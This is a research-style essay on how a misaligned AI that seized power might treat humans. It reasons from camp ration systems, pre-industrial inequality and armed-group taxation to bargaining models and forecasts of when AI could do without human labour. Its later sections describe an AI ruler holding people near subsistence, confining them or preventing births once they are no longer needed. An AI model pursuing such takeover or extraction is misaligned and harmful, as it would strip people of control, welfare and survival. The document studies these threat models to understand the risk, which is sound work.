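The Soviet and German camps of the twentieth century had written rules for how much food a person's work earned. Anne Applebaum's *Gulag* (2003) reports that Naftaly Frenkel, a prisoner who became an administrator, helped reorganise the Solovetsky Islands camp in the 1920s by sorting prisoners according to their strength.

| Prisoner's category | Bread per day | Meat per day |
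|---|---|---|
| Fit for heavy work | 800 grams | 80 grams |
| Fit for light work | 500 grams | 40 grams |
| Invalid | 400 grams | 40 grams |

Later camps tied rations more directly to how much of the daily work quota a prisoner or his brigade had completed. A prisoner who fell ill missed his quota, received less bread, grew weaker and fell further short the next day. Prisoners had a saying that the large ration killed, not the small one, because the extra bread did not replace the strength a man spent earning it.

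The camp authorities knew that underfeeding prisoners reduced the work they could do. In April 1939, Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, complained to the Soviet premier that the ration of 2,000 calories suited a prisoner who did no work, and that suppliers delivered only 65% to 70% of it. As a result, he wrote, 200,000 prisoners were too weak to be useful. Oleg Khlevniuk prints the letter in *The History of the Gulag* (2004). Beria wanted more food for the prisoners so that he could get more work from them, as the theory predicts. But food was short and the camps were a low priority. Rations fell again after the German invasion, and about a quarter of the prisoners died in 1942.

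Like the American slave-owners, the Gulag released people who were no longer worth feeding. Golfo Alexopoulos's *Illness and Inhumanity in Stalin's Gulag* (2017) describes how camps routinely freed prisoners who were close to death. This saved the expense of keeping them and left their deaths out of the camp statistics, so the official total of about 1.6 million deaths is probably too low. Historians disagree about the size of the undercount.

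Fritz Sauckel, whom Hitler put in charge of foreign labour in 1942, stated the owner's aim most clearly. He ordered that foreign workers be fed, sheltered and treated in such a way as to exploit them "to the highest possible extent at the lowest conceivable degree of expenditure". A ruler looking for the cheapest unit of work faces almost exactly this problem.

One answer was *Leistungsernährung*, or "performance feeding", which Adam Tooze describes in *The Wages of Destruction* (2006). Günther Falkenhahn, a mine director in Upper Silesia, kept the total amount of food the same but took some from foreign workers who produced less than the normal output and gave it to those who produced more. Other employers copied him.

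Such a scheme can raise output while it starves people. In the earlier example, a person needs 1 unit of food to survive, and does half a unit of work on 1.25 and a full unit on 2. An employer with 125 units of food can give 100 people 1.25 each and get 50 units of work. If he gives 2 each to 62 of them and nothing to the rest, he gets 62 units. The ration that gets the most work from each unit of food is well above bare survival here, but when food is scarce and people are plentiful, it gives him a reason to feed fewer of them.

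Firms that rented prisoners from the SS had even less reason to keep them alive, and Weld's point about hired slaves applies to them almost unchanged. At Monowitz, part of Auschwitz, the chemical company IG Farben paid 3 or 4 marks a day for each prisoner. It could send back those who became too ill to work and receive new prisoners in their place. The SS gassed many of those sent back.

### Rulers who destroyed labour they needed

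These rations were at least related to output, but in other cases rulers killed people whose work they badly wanted. Germany captured more than three million Soviet soldiers in 1941, while its farms and factories were short of workers. That October, the army's quartermaster-general, Eduard Wagner, cut the official ration for prisoners who were not working to 1,490 calories a day, against about 2,175 for those who were. Most prisoners had no work because the Nazi leadership had not yet agreed to bring large numbers of Soviet men into Germany. Many received less than the official ration.

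About two million of the Soviet prisoners of war were dead by the spring of 1942. That February, Werner Mansfeld, an official responsible for labour supply, said that Germany would have avoided its labour shortage if it had put the prisoners to work in time. He said there had been 3.9 million and only 1.1 million were left. The regime spent the next three years rounding up civilians in the east to replace them.

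The regime explicitly put killing Jews ahead of using their labour. When an official in the occupied Baltic asked in late 1941 whether to spare skilled Jewish workers, the ministry in Berlin replied that economic considerations should play no part. The SS set up a company in Poland to profit from Jewish labour, then on 3 and 4 November 1943 shot about 42,000 Jewish prisoners in the Lublin district, including the company's workers. Prisoners had recently revolted at the Treblinka and Sobibor death camps, and Himmler feared that others would do the same.

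Stalin's reasons were different, but he could be almost as careless with labour. He held power for more than twenty years and had about as complete a claim on his country's output as any ruler in history, so he fits Olson's description of a stationary bandit well. But he wanted the White Sea Canal finished in twenty months. Prisoners dug it largely by hand between 1931 and 1933, at least 12,000 of them died, and the canal was too shallow for most seagoing ships. In 1937 and 1938 his police shot nearly 700,000 people, including engineers and factory managers.

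An AI could make such choices without hating anyone, if it had a goal that occasionally mattered more to it than next year's labour, such as finishing a project early or removing people it thought might interfere. An optimist can fairly object that racial hatred drove one set of these decisions and deadlines and suspicion drove another, so they are failures of self-interest that tell us little about a rational AI. But the optimist is assuming, as defenders of slavery did, that an owner's interest in output would prevail over everything else he wanted.

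### Owners and an AI

Slave-owners and camp administrators resembled the AI in Thompson's model in the ways that matter most to the argument. They took nearly all of the output, the workers could not leave, and the workers' happiness counted for little. They also differed from the AI in several ways, some of which favour the people under the AI.

An AI need not feel the rage that Weld described in slave owners when they were disobeyed, so it might commit less of the cruelty that served no purpose. It would still have reason to punish some people to deter the rest, unless its surveillance made disobedience hopeless. Many of the worst conditions arose where the person in charge had no stake in the workers' future, such as an overseer paid by the crop, a camp commander with a quota or a company renting prisoners by the day. An AI could avoid that by supervising all the work itself or through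 systems that shared its goals.

Neonatal tetanus killed a large share of the babies born on Caribbean estates, and planters did not know that cutting and dressing the umbilical cord cleanly would have prevented most cases. An AI would know this, and if it wanted more workers in fifteen years, it would save most such babies using very few resources.

Fear of revolt led owners both to keep people quiet with holidays, gardens and family visits and to commit massacres. An AI that nobody could threaten would have less need for such concessions or massacres.

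Markets in people also had mixed effects. Because a child's sale price depended partly on the work the child could do as an adult, even an old or indebted owner had some interest in the child's long-term health. But the same market let planters replace workers who died and let owners separate families. A single dominant AI would have nobody to buy people from. Like planters in the British Caribbean after Britain banned the slave trade in 1807, it would have to rely on births to replace its workers. It would probably treat mothers and children better than planters did before the ban, but it would need only as many children as it had future work for.

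The difference from these historical cases that would hurt people most is that nobody would be outside the AI's arrangement. Jane Dougherty, a freed woman in Tennessee, petitioned a court in 1848 to let her stay in the state to care for her enslaved mother, whose owner's heirs were unwilling to help. The court agreed. Burrell, the blind man left by the road, survived because a neighbour took him in and the state repaid the expense. In both cases, somebody who did not own the old person had food to spare and was free to give it. Under an AI that took everything beyond what its workers needed, the old would depend on workers who had barely enough for themselves.

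## Check the record of rulers and armed groups

Slave-owners and camp administrators fed their workers. Most rulers instead taxed peasants who fed themselves, as Olson's stationary bandit does. These rulers had less control over how the peasants worked or how many children they raised. If the counterargument applies to such rulers too, most of their subjects should have lived only a little above subsistence while an elite took most of the surplus.

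*Pre-Industrial Inequality* (Milanovic, Lindert and Williamson, 2011) tested something close to this on 28 societies, from the Roman Empire in AD 14 to British India in 1947.

### How unequal a poor society can be

A very poor society cannot be very unequal for long, because the poor would die. Milanovic and colleagues imagine 100 people who each need 10 units to survive. If they produce 1,050 units, a ruler who leaves the other 99 just enough to live on gets 60. If they produce 2,000, he gets 1,010.

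Economists usually measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, when everyone has the same income, to 100, when one person has everything. When a tiny elite takes the whole surplus and everyone else lives at subsistence, the Gini is simply the elite's percentage share of total income. Suppose average income is α times subsistence. Out of every α units, ordinary people consume 1 and the elite takes the rest, so the highest Gini the society can sustain, as a fraction of 100, is

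G* = (α − 1)/α.

Milanovic and colleagues call this limit the inequality possibility frontier. They divide a society's actual Gini by the frontier to get the "inequality extraction ratio". At 100%, the society is as unequal as it can be without its poor dying off.

In the Roman Empire, average income was about 2.1 times subsistence, so the highest possible Gini was 1.1/2.1, or about 52 (52.6 using unrounded figures). The estimated Gini is 39.4, which gives an extraction ratio of 75%. If all of that inequality lay between a tiny elite and everybody else, the elite took 39.4% of income and the others lived on 60.6% of 2.1, or about 1.3 times subsistence. The last column of the table repeats this calculation for other societies. The results are only a rough guide, because ordinary people also had unequal incomes.

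| Society | Average income (subsistence = 1) | Highest possible Gini | Estimated Gini | Extraction ratio | Income outside a tiny elite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mughal India, 1750 | 1.8 | 43.4 | 48.9 | 113% | 0.9 |
| British India, 1947 | 2.1 | 51.3 | 49.7 | 97% | 1.1 |
| Roman Empire, AD 14 | 2.1 | 52.6 | 39.4 | 75% | 1.3 |
| Chile, 1861 | 4.3 | 76.8 | 63.7 | 83% | 1.6 |
| Java, 1924 | 3.0 | 66.9 | 32.1 | 48% | 2.0 |
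| England and Wales, 1801 | 6.7 | 85.0 | 51.5 | 61% | 3.2 |

The ratio averages 77% across all 28 societies, and is lowest in Java in 1924 and highest in Mughal India. A ratio above 100% could come from errors in the estimates, or from people living below subsistence for a while by borrowing or selling what they own.

So elites typically got about three quarters of the way to the limit, roughly as the counterargument predicts. But they may have stopped there for reasons that would not restrain every ruler. Milanovic and colleagues mention the risk of rebellion and the cost of policing, and in Thompson's model people could not rebel against the AI.

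The ratio also depends heavily on the income chosen as subsistence. Milanovic and colleagues use a deliberately low figure of $300 a year at 1990 prices. The economic historian Angus Maddison used $400, which would raise Rome's ratio from 75% to about 107%. The data do not show whether Romans outside the elite lived slightly above a very low minimum or right at a slightly higher one. The incomes are also estimates. For 18 of the societies, they come from social tables, which list each class with its approximate size and earnings, and the table for China in 1880 has only three classes.

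Milanovic and colleagues describe all four societies with ratios of about 100% or more as colonies. Milanovic later expanded the collection to 41 social tables in *Towards an Explanation of Inequality in Premodern Societies* (2018) and again found that elites in colonies extracted more. There are exceptions, such as Java, which was a Dutch colony, but the pattern fits McGuire's point that a population that treats its own members fairly may still tax a colony as hard as an autocrat would. An AI that gave no weight to people's interests would have even less in common with them than a colonial government had with its subjects.

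England's history supports the optimists. Between 1290 and 1759, average income rose from 2.1 to 5.9 times subsistence, while the extraction ratio fell from 69% to 55%. By the rough calculation above, income outside the elite rose from about 1.3 to 3.2 times subsistence. The elite became much richer but did not take all the growth, which is what the tax model predicts when people's work becomes more productive. But although Chile's average income in 1861 was twice Rome's, its ordinary people may have been only slightly better off than Rome's.

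The modern countries on the same territories have an average ratio of 44%, even though their average Gini is only slightly lower than in the past. They are much richer, so they could be far more unequal than they are. Most of them also let people vote, form unions and move to better jobs, so their lower ratio is weak evidence about how a ruler without those constraints would share the gains from growth.

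### Bandits who settle

Historical income tables cannot show what the same people would have had without a ruler. The best evidence on that comes from the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the government lost control of large areas in the 1990s and armed groups began to tax villages and mines.

In 2000, electronics firms expected Sony's new PlayStation 2 to need a lot of coltan, a mineral mined in Congo. The price of coltan rose from $90 to $590 a kilogram, then collapsed at the end of the year. Congolese armed groups did not cause the rise, so Sánchez de la Sierra (2020), in *On the Origins of the State*, could use it to find out what makes bandits settle. Surveyors spent a week in each of 239 villages, reconstructing which groups had controlled the village and its mines in every year since 1995.

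Coltan is bulky, and porters carry it out in sacks of up to 75 kilograms. When its price rose, armed groups took over coltan mines, especially those near airstrips. They set up customs posts and provided security. In 2000, as the takeovers began, the share of coltan areas that were attacked rose by 65 percentage points, compared with 25 points in gold areas.

A customs post at a gold mine collects very little, because a miner finds at most a few grams a day and can easily hide or swallow it. When the gold price rose sharply after 2006, the groups settled instead in the villages where miners' families spent their money. They sold work permits, taxed the food markets and set up offices to collect what people owed.

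This is close to what Olson's theory predicts. But Sánchez de la Sierra also found that when coltan became valuable, groups dismantled the tax offices and courts they had been running in the nearby villages. The groups had provided courts because courts helped them collect revenue, and the customs posts brought in more money with less effort.

Whether people gained depended on who ruled them. Sánchez de la Sierra measured welfare by how many cattle a village's households acquired, how many weddings the village held and how many people moved there. Welfare rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation under a militia, and by about a third under units of the Congolese army, which taxed villages illegally. It did not detectably change under groups from outside, which mostly represented foreign ethnic interests. These groups still provided security at the mines about as often as the others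 did.

Sánchez de la Sierra's model attributes the difference to how much each group cares about the people it taxes. If that is right, the outsiders are the best comparison for a misaligned AI, and their subjects gained nothing measurable from settled rule. But the evidence is mixed. The gains under militias came mainly from large regional ones, which households regarded as legitimate in only 20% of cases, compared with 17% for the outsiders, so something other than goodwill may have made the militias better rulers.

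### What happened when bandits lost their villages

From 2005, factions of the FDLR, a Rwandan rebel group, controlled most of the remote Basile district. They charged poll taxes in 94% of their villages and tolls in 83%, and ran courts. An average household paid them about $65 a year, perhaps 7% to 11% of its income. Attacks by any armed group were about half as common there as elsewhere, and the chiefs of some villages had invited the FDLR to provide security.

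In 2009 the Congolese army and the United Nations sent about 30,000 soldiers against at most 4,000 FDLR fighters, who retreated into a nearby forest without a fight. The fighters later returned to the villages they had been taxing and robbed them (Henn, Mugaruka and colleagues, 2024, *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*).

The chance that the FDLR would attack one of these villages in a given year rose by 24 percentage points, from about 7%. Nine tenths of the increase came from pillage. The fighters usually came at night, avoided villages where the army was present and used informants to find the richer households, so they seem to have wanted goods more than revenge or territory. Other armed groups did not become more violent. The raids continued for four or five years, until the army secured the area and the fighters moved away. One villager in the region said that groups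 without lasting control of a village prefer to pillage because "there is nothing for them to save".

This is probably the clearest evidence for Olson's mechanism. The men, the villages and the weapons stayed the same, and only the prospect of future taxes changed. It also shows that little else had been protecting the villagers. Some victims had lived beside the raiders for years and knew them by name.

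The villagers' money losses, however, may have fallen. The soldiers who replaced the FDLR also collected informal taxes, but they took about $10,600 a year from each village, compared with $17,900 before. A pillage cost a village about $5,500 on average, and the yearly chance of pillage rose by 22 percentage points. If raided villages suffered one raid a year, that rise added roughly $1,200 to a village's expected yearly losses, much less than the $7,300 it saved in tax. But the yearly chance of kidnapping also rose by 24 points, and that of rape by 18. In this case, settled extraction was better than plunder mainly because it was less violent, even though it did not leave people with more of what they produced.

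The FDLR's tax was also well below the revenue-maximising rates in the tax model, which ranged from a third to nine tenths of income. But these households were extremely poor, and a tenth of their income may have been most of what they could give up, so the low rate is not necessarily a sign of restraint.

### Better than anarchy, and well off

Both Congo studies compare life under a settled ruler with life under raiders or where no armed group is in control. People often do better under the settled ruler, which is all Olson claimed. That doesn't mean they live well. To judge that, we have to compare them with similar people who have neither such a ruler nor raiders.

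San Salvador, the capital of El Salvador, is an unusually good comparison. In 1996 the United States began deporting members of two Californian gangs, MS-13 and 18th Street, to El Salvador, which had no significant criminal organisations at the time. The gangs quickly took over parts of the capital and kept them until 2022. They guarded the borders of their territories, many of which followed major roads, and checked the identity cards of people crossing them.

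Melnikov, Schmidt-Padilla and Sviatschi (2025), in *Gangs, labor mobility, and development*, compared people who lived just inside these borders with people who lived just outside. They used regression discontinuity, which tests for a sudden change at the border. Two streets 50 metres apart share the same climate, city government and local economy, so if incomes drop sharply between them, gang control is the most likely reason.

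Households just inside gang territory earned about $350 less a month than those just outside, in a sample where the average was $625. They were also 21 percentage points less likely to own a car, and people there were 15 points less likely to have finished high school. In the 1992 census, before the gangs arrived, the two sides were alike in housing, education and possessions. The income gap was about the same among people who had never moved, so migration across the borders does not explain it.

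Extortion doesn't explain the gap, because the gangs raided neighbouring areas too and people on both sides were equally exposed to it. Melnikov and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the borders, which kept many residents of gang areas from reaching the largest and best-paying firms in other parts of the city. The share of people who worked in gang territory jumped from about 6% just outside the border to 55% just inside. The household income gap was about 40% smaller for residents who did work outside, though they may have differed from their neighbours in other ways.

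The gangs kept their borders closed to shut out rivals and police informants, because they cared more about staying alive than about their residents' wages. By Olson's logic, they should have wanted residents to take the best jobs they could find, since the gangs lived mainly on extortion. Closing the borders reduced the gangs' own income, and an ordinary member earned at most $15 a week.

These gangs are an imperfect example of a stationary bandit. Police and rivals threatened them constantly, and the government went on providing schools and clinics in their territory. A dominant AI would have no police to fear and might let people work wherever they produced most. It would still confine them if it expected them to flee or organise against it, and like the gangs, it would weigh that risk against their lost output.

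Residents of gang territory were also far from subsistence. More than nine in ten households had a television, and most had a telephone. The Salvadoran case therefore shows that a settled ruler with a stake in people's income can make them much poorer than their neighbours, but not that such a ruler pushes them down to subsistence.

### Which services a ruler pays for

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011) that autocrats also treat people of the same income very differently depending on how useful they are. In their theory, a leader stays in power by satisfying the supporters he cannot do without. An autocrat needs only a few generals, officials and relatives, and can pay them directly, while a democratic leader needs millions of supporters and can satisfy them only with services that benefit nearly everyone.

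He still needs revenue to pay them, so he needs people who can work. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith therefore expect him to fund basic schooling and basic health care for workers, but to neglect infants and the old, who produce nothing for him now. They also expect him to be wary of higher education, which helps people organise against him. Their prediction is almost the same as the one about an AI in the counterargument.

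In *The Non-Democratic Roots of Mass Education* (2021), Agustina Paglayan found that most countries had expanded primary schooling well before they became democracies, and that democracy on average did little to expand it further. This could be explained by rulers' need for skilled workers, but Paglayan argues that they built schools mainly to teach obedience.

Studies conflict on whether democracy reduces infant deaths. Masayuki Kudamatsu's 2012 paper compared babies born to the same African mothers before and after their countries became democracies. It found that deaths in the first year fell by about 12 per thousand births, which supports the claim that autocrats neglect infants. Michael Ross's *Is Democracy Good for the Poor?* (2006) found little or no effect of democracy on infant and child deaths worldwide. Ross argued that earlier studies had exaggerated the benefit because they left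 out autocracies that had good records on child survival but published little data.

If autocrats looked after workers and neglected everybody else, democracy should make less difference to adults' health than to infants'. In a 2019 study of 170 countries, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues found something closer to the reverse. Life expectancy at age 15, excluding deaths from HIV, rose by about 3% in the ten years after a country became democratic, and the benefits were clearest for conditions such as heart disease and road injuries. Heart disease mostly kills people late in their working lives or after them, so that part of the result could still fit the theory. The result for road injuries is harder to fit, because they kill many young workers, whom an autocrat should want to keep alive.

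The evidence for the prediction about old people is weaker. In a 2004 paper, Casey Mulligan, Ricard Gil and Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that democracies and autocracies spent similar shares of national income on pensions, after allowing for differences in wealth and population. They also found that autocracies were more likely to torture, execute and censor people.

Higher education doesn't fit the pattern either. David Stasavage found in 2005 that African governments facing competitive elections spent more on primary schools but no more on universities, so autocrats there had not been singling out universities for low funding. The Soviet Union trained enormous numbers of scientists and engineers, and about 12 million students graduated from Chinese universities in 2025. A ruler who wants advanced weapons and industry needs educated people, even if they are harder to control.

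Human autocrats therefore don't sort people by usefulness as neatly as Bueno de Mesquita and Smith suggest, and some of the reasons would not apply to an AI. Autocrats have parents and children, and so do the soldiers and officials they rely on. A general who expects to retire has an interest in pensions, and a party that claims to serve the people may fund hospitals partly because its members believe in the cause. An AI that gave human welfare no weight and needed no human supporters would have none of these reasons to look after people who could not work. It would have a reason to fund universities, but only while it needed their graduates' skills.

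## Put an AI in the ruler's place

A king or planter could replace any particular worker, but he knew he would need workers for as long as he ruled. An AI might need people for only a few years, so its treatment of them would also depend on how much it could produce without them. Mohseni built a model around that quantity in November 2026.

### A bargain with an AI

In the model, people and the AI divide one unit of resources, such as land, energy and materials. People get a share x and the AI gets the rest. People's payoff is

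u(x) = 1 − e^(−sx),

where s is the productivity of resources in human hands. The payoff rises with x, but by less and less, and never reaches 1. Before the AI, people had all the resources and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − e^(−1), or about 0.63. This is the pre-AI baseline. The AI's technology makes s larger. If s is 10, people need only a tenth of the resources to live as well as before. Mohseni writes x_h for the share that restores the baseline.

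The AI in the model can care about people to any degree, but the case that matters here is an AI that cares only about its own output. It is fully productive as long as people get at least a share x̄, which keeps human labour, institutions and infrastructure going. If they get less, its productivity falls to a fraction θ of the full rate. So θ measures the AI's independence. At θ = 0 it produces nothing without people, and at θ = 1 it loses nothing without them. Leaving out a factor for the AI's capability, its output is

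1 − x if x is at least x̄, and θ(1 − x) if x is smaller.

The share x̄ has much the same role as the cost-minimising consumption in the feeding model, but it also has to fund things like power grids and schools.

If the two sides fail to agree, the AI takes all the resources and produces θ alone. People lose a fraction δ of their baseline, either in a fight or because the AI outbids them for land and energy, and keep 0.63(1 − δ). These are the disagreement points, and neither side accepts less. How they divide the rest depends on the AI's bargaining power p, a number between 0 and 1 that stands for advantages such as patience and speed. They settle on the share that maximises

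(people's gain)^(1 − p) × (the AI's gain)^p,

where each side measures its gain from its disagreement point. As p approaches 1, the AI gets the best deal that people would still accept. Nobody has to negotiate in words. The model needs only two sides whose conduct affects each other, and a division that depends on what each would have without cooperation.

### How little the AI has to pay

An AI that gives people a share x keeps 1 − x, and alone it would produce θ. It therefore gains from cooperation only if x is below 1 − θ. People do better than before the AI only if x is above x_h, and they keep working only if x is at least x̄. A share that meets all these conditions exists exactly when

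θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h).

This is Mohseni's Proposition 1. The AI's capability cancels out because a more capable AI gains more from cooperation and could produce more alone, both in the same proportion. So a good bargain remains possible even if the AI becomes far more powerful, as long as it needs people as much as before.

People also have leverage if they can damage the AI. If the AI would lose a fraction γ of its full output in a conflict, it will accept shares up to 1 − θ + γ. But the same damage is a smaller fraction of a larger output, so this leverage shrinks as the AI's output grows, unless people's power to do damage grows too.

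Proposition 2 concerns the bargain the two sides reach. As the AI's bargaining power becomes complete, people get the larger of their disagreement payoff and u(x̄), the payment that keeps them working.

Suppose s is 10, x̄ is 0.02, θ is 0.5, and a conflict would reduce people's payoff by 80% from its baseline. Then x_h is 0.1, and any share between 0.1 and 0.5 would leave both sides better off than they would be apart. With complete bargaining power, the AI gives people 0.02. They accept because their payoff is 1 − e^(−0.2), or 0.18, compared with 0.13 after a conflict. They live about as well as they would have on a fifth of their resources before the AI existed, although the AI would lose nearly half its output without them.

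| AI's independence θ | Share of baseline people would lose in a conflict | Payoff if bargaining fails | Payoff from x̄ | What people get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 80% | 0.13 | none | 0.13 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.32 | none | 0.32 |

People live on the bare working payment only in the top row. If a conflict would cost them just half of their baseline, they would refuse to work for 0.18, and the AI has to raise their share to nearly 0.04. They also lose nothing when the AI becomes independent, because what they could manage without its cooperation already determined their payoff.

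Bargaining power makes an even larger difference. If p is 0.5 in the first row, the formula gives people 0.80, well above the baseline. They fall below the baseline once p exceeds about 0.74.

If the AI has complete bargaining power, it keeps paying 0.02 as it becomes more independent, until θ reaches 0.98, and then stops paying. People would notice no change in their living standards before the payments stopped.

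Mohseni also follows an illustrative path on which the AI's independence, its bargaining power and human losses from conflict all rise together. People fall below their baseline when θ reaches about 0.34, although exchange could in principle keep them above it until θ reached 0.67. Across 16,384 combinations of parameters, the condition in Proposition 1 held in 62%, but exchange alone left both sides better off in only 37%. These percentages depend on the parameter ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities.

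A payoff of 0.18 for humanity as a whole could mean eight billion poor people, or a fairly well-fed workforce and a much larger number of people who get nothing. Which is more likely depends on what an AI would need people for and how many it would need.

### The work that AI still needs

In *Self-sufficient AI*, a post on her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) describes what an AI population would have to do to survive if all humans suddenly died. To avoid shutting down, it would have to repair and eventually replace its power supply and the buildings that house its chips. To grow, it would have to mine very pure quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power stations. Cotra wrote in January 2026 that AIs clearly couldn't do all this yet.

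The dependence is clearest in construction. In a 2026 survey, 58% of American construction firms said that data-centre projects were increasing competition for workers, according to Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*. The projects most need carpenters, electricians, heavy-equipment operators, concrete workers and general labourers, and they pay about 32% more than other construction jobs. Scarce workers can get such terms when they are free to go elsewhere. A data centre needs far fewer people to run than to build, according to Business Report's *The AI data center boom is sparking fierce competition for skilled labor*, so an AI content with its existing buildings would need fewer electricians than one that wanted to expand.

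In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee disagree about how soon machines could take over such work. Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the equipment and textbooks behind. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of technicians know things that nobody has written down, such as the settings that stop one machine from failing. Cotra replies that firms have a strong financial reason to train AI on this knowledge, and that a more capable AI could work much of it out from textbooks and trial and error.

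The remaining work is also scattered. If the AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be there to do whatever the robots can't. Others have to climb telephone poles or drag cables through crawl spaces. Lee expects machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs while a person stands by for the rest.

Today's AI industry also needs money from people. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) examines when automation could pay for its own further development without savings from human wages, a point it calls "breakaway". An AI ruler could take the resources instead of buying them, so it could stop depending on people's money as soon as it came to power.

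Cotra guesses that running today's AI population takes tens of millions of people. Fifty million would be about 0.6% of humanity. Her guess may leave out some of the farmers, nurses and parents those workers need, but even if each worker needed nine others, the AI would have a use for only about 6% of the people now alive. An AI with bigger plans would need more, and nobody has mapped the supply chain well enough to give a reliable figure. But on any estimate of this size, most people's survival would depend on something other than the AI's need for labour.

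Cotra and Lee also discuss a halfway stage, in which people wear cameras and earpieces and an AI tells them exactly what to do. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can replace people at a reasonable cost, though he hopes people would refuse. He thinks it would need tens of millions of workers, while Cotra suggests a few thousand. The workers' position would be close to the worst case in the earlier models of forced labour, because the AI would see everything they did and they would have no knowledge or judgement that it couldn't supply itself.

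### Robots and forecasts

In January 2026, Cotra thought a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. Lee puts the chance of one within twenty years at less than 10%. His median estimate is fifty years, and he gives a 10% or 20% chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree mainly about robots. Manufacturers already produce thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, but these aren't yet very useful. Cotra suspects that the main problem is their brains, as it was with self-driving cars, and that better AI will fix it. Lee thinks the bodies are also far behind. A human hand has many touch sensors and heals when cut. A human body can work for decades, while a robot prototype may run for an hour or two on a charge and need repair after a few days. Lee expects the move from a good prototype to hundreds of millions of cheap,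 reliable robots to take ten to twenty years.

Damon Binder, a physicist by training, holds a view closer to Cotra's. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he notes that operators have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, so machines can do skilled physical work if something competent controls them. By his estimate, a $30,000 robot that replaces a worker paid $30 an hour could pay for itself in 1,000 hours, or six weeks of working around the clock.

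That calculation uses an ordinary American wage. If an AI held people at subsistence and each hour of their work cost it $2, the same robot would have to work 15,000 hours, or about twenty months without a break, to pay for itself, even if it cost nothing to run. A robot that wore out in a year would never pay for itself. So cheap human labour would give the AI less reason to replace people, and harsh terms might make the arrangement last longer.

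Binder also used official US data on what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate that a fully automated economy could double its output about once a year without any new technology. Building that economy would take longer. Even if AI could already do all cognitive work, electricity generation would take about four years to double, and factories might hire more people during the boom.

Binder considers what would happen if people still had to do one task in twenty. Workers from the other nineteen could move to that task, so production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers. He expects machines to have learned the remaining tasks by then. But if nothing can be produced without those tasks, an AI that has automated 95% of the work still has a θ of zero.

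Cotra makes a similar distinction in a later post on Planned Obsolescence. She uses "adequacy" for the point at which machines can first produce anything in an industry without people, however badly, which in Mohseni's terms is when θ rises above zero. "Supremacy" is the point at which removing people would increase output, because their work no longer makes up for the food they eat and the trouble of dealing with them. This is roughly where θ passes 1 − x̄ and the payments stop.

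Agriculture has used machines for centuries without reaching adequacy. If the same is true of the whole AI supply chain, θ could stay at zero through most of the automation and then rise to nearly one in a few years. People would keep the leverage of being needed longer than one would expect from the number of robots, and then lose it quickly.

An AI would not have to replace all of Earth's industry to become independent of people. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) considers machine industry in space, where an AI wouldn't need air or farmland. It estimates that building this industry would take roughly several decades to a century, even with much better robotics. The AI's dependence on Earth would decline in stages, and for most of that time it would still benefit from Earth's factories, energy and equipment, and might badly need them.

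### Horses, and cheaper ways to get the work

Yudkowsky and Soares think people would not stay useful. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that for almost any goal, an AI could do better by using the matter and energy that sustain people for something else. There are far better ways to generate electricity, for example, than keeping people in pods, as the machines do in *The Matrix*. Even if an AI did need human beings for something, the people alive now would probably not be the best ones for it, and the AI could clone or breed others. That arrangement would not last either, just as farmers will keep far fewer cows if companies succeed in their efforts to make beef without them.

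This is a good argument about an AI with very advanced technology, but it is less convincing about the first decades, when people already exist, repair themselves and can do a great variety of jobs, and the better machines have yet to be built. Lee compares the human body to a bird. Engineers can build aeroplanes that outperform birds in many ways, but they can't build anything with a bird's energy efficiency that can also land on a branch. He allows that an intelligent enough AI would probably find a substitute for human workers, perhaps after decades.

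The horse is the best-known example of a worker that machines replaced. Horse numbers fell by more than 80% from their peak around 1910, according to *But we still have horses. Why wouldn't AI keep us around?* on the same website. Some of the remaining horses were still useful on farms, and others had owners who loved them. Mohseni also cites the microbe *Monocercomonoides*. Almost all complex cells have mitochondria, but this microbe lost them after it acquired another way to do their essential work.

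Unlike horses, people can retrain. Mohseni accepts that new tasks for people might keep appearing, in which case the AI's dependence on them need not end. But a new task keeps the AI dependent only if people can do it more cheaply than a machine, and that gets harder as machines become more general.

The speed of the change would also matter. An AI that needed fewer and fewer workers could reduce their numbers by preventing births, without killing anyone. A human population with no births takes roughly forty years to halve. That might be fast enough if Lee's median of fifty years is right, but on Cotra's forecast, most of the workers would still be alive when the AI stopped needing them.

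Noah Smith's argument for continued human employment rests on comparative advantage. Suppose a unit of computing can design ten chips or inspect ten pipes in an hour, while a person can inspect two pipes but can't design chips. The AI is better at both jobs. But if its computing is limited, it gains by giving inspections to people, because each hour a person spends inspecting frees a fifth of an hour of computing, enough to design two more chips.

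This works because the amount of computing is fixed. Suppose the energy and materials that support a person for an hour could instead build and run a quarter of a unit of computing. That would produce two and a half designs, so the AI would do better without the person. Smith recognises that if energy can be turned into computing, the AI could gain by starving people to make more AI.

Even while people are worth keeping, comparative advantage doesn't ensure that they live well. An hour of the inspector's work is worth no more than the fifth of an hour of computing it replaces, so its value falls as computing gets cheaper. Mohseni points out that comparative advantage shows only that people add something, which makes θ less than 1. The bargain is good only if they add more than the share they need to live as well as before. If people slow the machines down, as a human partner now does in computer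 chess, they add nothing.

### Dependence without a ruler

The report has so far considered a single AI that decides how to treat people. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) tests Butler's prediction that machines would be kind because they needed us, but in a setting where no one makes that decision. Many AI systems reproduce through copying and deployment, and the types that reproduce fastest become common. Each system can spend some of its resources on a service to people or use everything to make more copies of itself.

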